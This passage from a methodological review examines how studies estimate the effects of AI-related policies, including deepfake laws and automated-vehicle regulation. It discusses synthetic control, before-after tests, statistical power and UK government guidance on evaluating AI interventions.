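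The rises also look too large to be mostly displacement from MrDeepfakes. That site recorded 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Its recent rate may have been higher, but Website A alone gained 737 a week. Most of that increase must have come from elsewhere, and the most likely source is growth in the making of deepfakes.

The Act's removal duty played no part in these results, because platforms had a year from the signing to set up a process for removal requests and the data end in September 2025, before that deadline. The study is therefore about the announcement of the law and the threat of prosecution.

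#### Which estimate to report

The same weekly counts would allow most of the other estimators. A before-after estimate would include all growth in AI pornography. Difference-in-differences, with every category weighted equally, would probably do worse than synthetic control because its weights are not chosen to match the earlier path. An interrupted time series would also be useful because the category's own earlier trend already reflects the spread of AI tools, but it would still fail if that growth accelerated in June.

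Averaging these estimates would not help much, because none of them can adjust for a surge in AI-generated posts that began after the vote. Synthetic control is a defensible choice for the narrower question of whether AI-generated posts rose relative to other pornography on the site. It is better to report a range for the effect of the vote and the closure.

Suppose that, without the two events, the AI-generated category would have risen above the mix by d posts in the first week, 2d in the second and so on. Over 23 weeks, the average gap would be 12d. This would explain the entire result of 103 if d were about 8.6, or roughly 1 percent of the category's average of 900 posts a week. If d could be anywhere from zero to 18 posts, or 2 percent of that average, the combined effect would lie between −113 (103 − 216) and +103. The 2 percent limit is only illustrative, but it seems modest for AI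 images in 2025. Even the direction of the effect on Website B is therefore uncertain.

By the same calculation, the deepfake category on Website A would have to outgrow the others by about 61 posts a week, or 4 percent of its average. This result is more robust, but the gap was already widening before the vote, which is direct evidence of some such drift.

AI-generated pornography of invented people would be a better comparison group, because it depends on the same tools but falls outside the law. The forum categories do not separate it from images of real people, but a researcher could label a sample of posts from their text. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro labelled 1,000 4chan threads this way and found that 86 percent requested synthetic explicit images of real people.

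### Incident reports before and after policy events

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, use a different kind of outcome, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection of harms compiled mostly from news reports. Their main purpose is to classify how a type of harm develops, much as health agencies classify the phases of an epidemic. They also run separate before-after analyses for automated vehicles and deepfakes.

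#### Automated vehicles

The vehicle data contain 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025. Abraham and colleagues select 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three launches. For each event, they compare average monthly incidents in the six months before with the six months after, using a t-test. They then adjust the p-values for the number of tests. None of the 17 changes is statistically significant.

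The tests had almost no statistical power, so they provide little evidence about whether the regulations worked. The database records about 0.6 vehicle incidents a month, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. With six months of data on each side of a regulation and typical variation, a change has to exceed roughly 1.1 incidents a month to be significant at the 5 percent level, even before the adjustment for 17 tests. A regulation that ended every incident would lower the average by only 0.6, so its effect would normally not be significant.

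The identifying assumption is that the number of reported incidents would have stayed level without the event. This assumption is hard to use when two events occur close together. Uber suspended its testing within nine days of the fatal crash of one of its test vehicles in March 2018, so the crash and the suspension have the same six-month windows and the same estimate, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations. The data cannot show how much each contributed.

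Regulators also tend to act after bad news. In May 2016 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in a crash, and reported incidents rose by 0.84 standard deviations in the following six months. In September the American road-safety regulator published its first policy on automated vehicles, and reported incidents then fell by 1.17 standard deviations. The crash had drawn attention in the months before the policy, so part of the fall was probably regression to the mean, which would make the policy look more effective than it was. In other cases, an intervention leads journalists to report incidents they would otherwise have ignored, which makes the intervention look harmful.

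The October 2023 suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company, is an example of the second bias that Abraham and colleagues could check. Companies that test automated vehicles in California must report every collision to the state within ten days. The direction of the change differs between the two sources.

| Outcome | Change after Cruise suspended operations |
|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database, all companies | Up by 0.37 standard deviations |
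| Mandatory collision reports, Cruise only | From 6–8 a month to near zero |

The suspension drew heavy news coverage when Cruise's cars had stopped having collisions. More generally, monthly news-based incidents and mandatory collision reports had a correlation of only 0.12, so no choice of estimator would have fixed the news-based outcome measure.

When the data come from the mandatory reports, the choice of estimator hardly matters for Cruise. The before-after estimate is a fall of about seven collisions a month. An analyst could also subtract the change at Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, though Waymo may have had more collisions because it gained some of Cruise's passengers. Under any credible counterfactual, though, Cruise would have kept operating and had some collisions, so selecting the before-after estimate is defensible.

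An estimate of the number of collisions does not show whether driving became safer, because the analyst needs collisions per mile for that. Between December 2020 and November 2024, test vehicles covered 23.4 million miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Monthly counts were flat while the rate per mile fell slightly, but the fall was well within the range of chance (p = 0.27).

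#### Deepfakes

The deepfake data contain 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. No authority counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues use the number of GitHub users who had starred eight open-source deepfake tools as a proxy, giving older stars less weight. They also adjust for Google searches for "deepfake". The outcome is the part of the monthly incident count that these variables and a curved time trend do not explain.

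They compare this outcome in the three months before and after 22 events, and in the six months before and after four "waves" of policies. The table gives the change, in standard deviations, for some of them.

| Event or wave | Date | Window on each side | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's deepfake detection challenge | December 2019 | 3 months | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| TikTok's policy update | August 2020 | 3 months | −1.78 | 0.002 |
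| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 months | +0.29 | 0.068 |
| Early laws and platform bans | January 2020 | 6 months | +1.00 | 0.007 |
| Technical standards | January 2022 | 6 months | +1.12 | 0.007 |
| International agreements | October 2023 | 6 months | +0.26 | 0.377 |
| Labels on platforms | March 2024 | 6 months | −0.16 | 0.378 |

Significant effects appear only for deepfakes, and they go in both directions. Abraham and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive, but they conclude that early action by platforms such as TikTok reduced the risk and that broad frameworks failed because they could not reach anonymous users. They suggest that the vehicle results differ because companies such as Uber respond quickly to a crash.

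These explanations may be right, but the tests give them little support. Before March 2022, the database recorded only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month. At that rate, a three-month window around TikTok's update would typically contain one incident or none. A p-value of 0.002 from so few events probably arises because the model gives months without incidents very similar scores, which makes the background noise look small.

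The timing is also evidence against TikTok's policy as the cause. Abraham and colleagues search the series for abrupt shifts and find a drop starting in July 2020, the month before the update, and a rise starting in March 2022, within six months after the technical standards. The dates of such shifts are approximate, but in a before-after comparison either shift will look like the effect of any policy introduced at about the same time.

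Many of the before-after windows overlap. Facebook's detection challenge, a Californian law and Facebook's ban all date from the five weeks after 1 December 2019. An American executive order, a code of conduct from the G7 countries and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety all date from 30 October to 1 November 2023, so a before-after comparison cannot estimate their effects separately.

For most of the period, the estimates are probably biased upward. Tools, users and journalists' interest were all increasing, and the adjustments account for this only roughly, so policies look less effective than they were. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increases around the first two waves to an upward trend that had already begun. The adjustment can also bias estimates downward. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period,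 yet the adjusted signal was close to its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars. If stars overstate real use, the adjustment would hide a worsening problem. Adjusting for Google searches is also problematic because a law or scandal can itself prompt searches.

An analyst with these data could try other estimators. She could fit a trend to several years of data before each policy instead of three months. For TikTok's update, she could compare incidents on TikTok with those on other platforms, provided that the reports name the platform and few users moved between them. For the laws in Texas, California and Minnesota, she could compare victims in different states, although the people who make deepfakes may live anywhere. With so few incidents before 2022, none of these would give a precise estimate of the early policies' effects.

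Averaging the 22 estimates would be a mistake, because they concern different interventions and several cover the same months. Selecting the before-after estimate is not defensible either, because the outcome was already changing. If the analyst believes that incidents were on a rising trend, each before-after estimate is an upper limit on the policy's effect, apart from sampling error. Under that assumption, the first wave of laws and bans changed the adjusted signal by at most +1.00 and may well have reduced it, but this rules out very little because there is no lower limit.

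#### Two studies of two different effects

Both studies of deepfakes and policy report that harm did not fall, but they estimate different effects. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count posts on three pornographic sites after a House vote and the closure of a competitor. Abraham and colleagues count incidents reported in the press, mostly around other policies, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act is not among their 22 events. Because the studies share neither an intervention nor an outcome, their results should not be averaged or treated as the two ends of a range.

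Their agreement is also weak triangulation, because improvements in AI tools would increase both the number of forum posts and the number of incidents in the news, which could hide a benefit in both studies.

### The British guidance, and preparing for the next law

Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), which the UK government published, covers the use of AI in government and public services. It supplements the Magenta Book, the Treasury's general evaluation handbook. The guidance does not cover laws that regulate AI, but most of its advice applies to them.

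Evaluators should first look for a way to run an experiment. The guidance describes three: randomising who gets access to a system, randomising when they get it, and giving everyone access but randomising who receives training or encouragement to use it. If no experiment is feasible, officials can introduce the system in stages to allow a difference-in-differences analysis, or use a cut-off score to decide who gets it and compare people just above and below the cut-off. For complicated changes with unclear outcomes, the guidance suggests "theory-based" methods, in which evaluators set out how the intervention should work and gather evidence on each step, without aiming for a precise number.

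Several other recommendations address problems in the two deepfake studies:

- Collect baseline data early, before people start to react to the intervention. The guidance notes that they may react in anticipation, as users of Website A perhaps did.
- Describe exactly what the comparison group received.
- Expect the system to change, evaluate it repeatedly, and state which AI model was in use.

Even defining the outcome can be hard. In one of the guidance's invented cases, a department uses AI to flag possible fraud in grant applications and randomises which officers see the flags. The evaluators can count rejections, but nobody knows for certain which were correct, so they have to infer this from appeals. Laws on AI safety have the same difficulty, since a rise in reported incidents after a reporting law may mean that the law is working.

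Researchers could still collect a baseline for the RAISE Act by running a fixed set of safety tests on each large developer's current models before January 2027 and keeping the exact versions and settings. Repeating the tests on later models would measure changes without relying on news coverage or voluntary reports. The comparison would not show what caused the changes, and some developers have probably already begun to comply.

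Regulators can also randomise parts of a law that they cannot randomise as a whole. A duty to remove intimate images applies to so many websites that no agency can inspect them all in the first month. If the agency chose the order of inspections by lottery, researchers could estimate the effect of inspection by comparing inspected sites with those still waiting. The agency could also send a letter explaining the duty to randomly chosen sites, which is a version of the encouragement design. Researchers would have to watch for users who move from inspected sites to uninspected ones. There are too few frontier developers for a lottery to produce groups large enough to compare.
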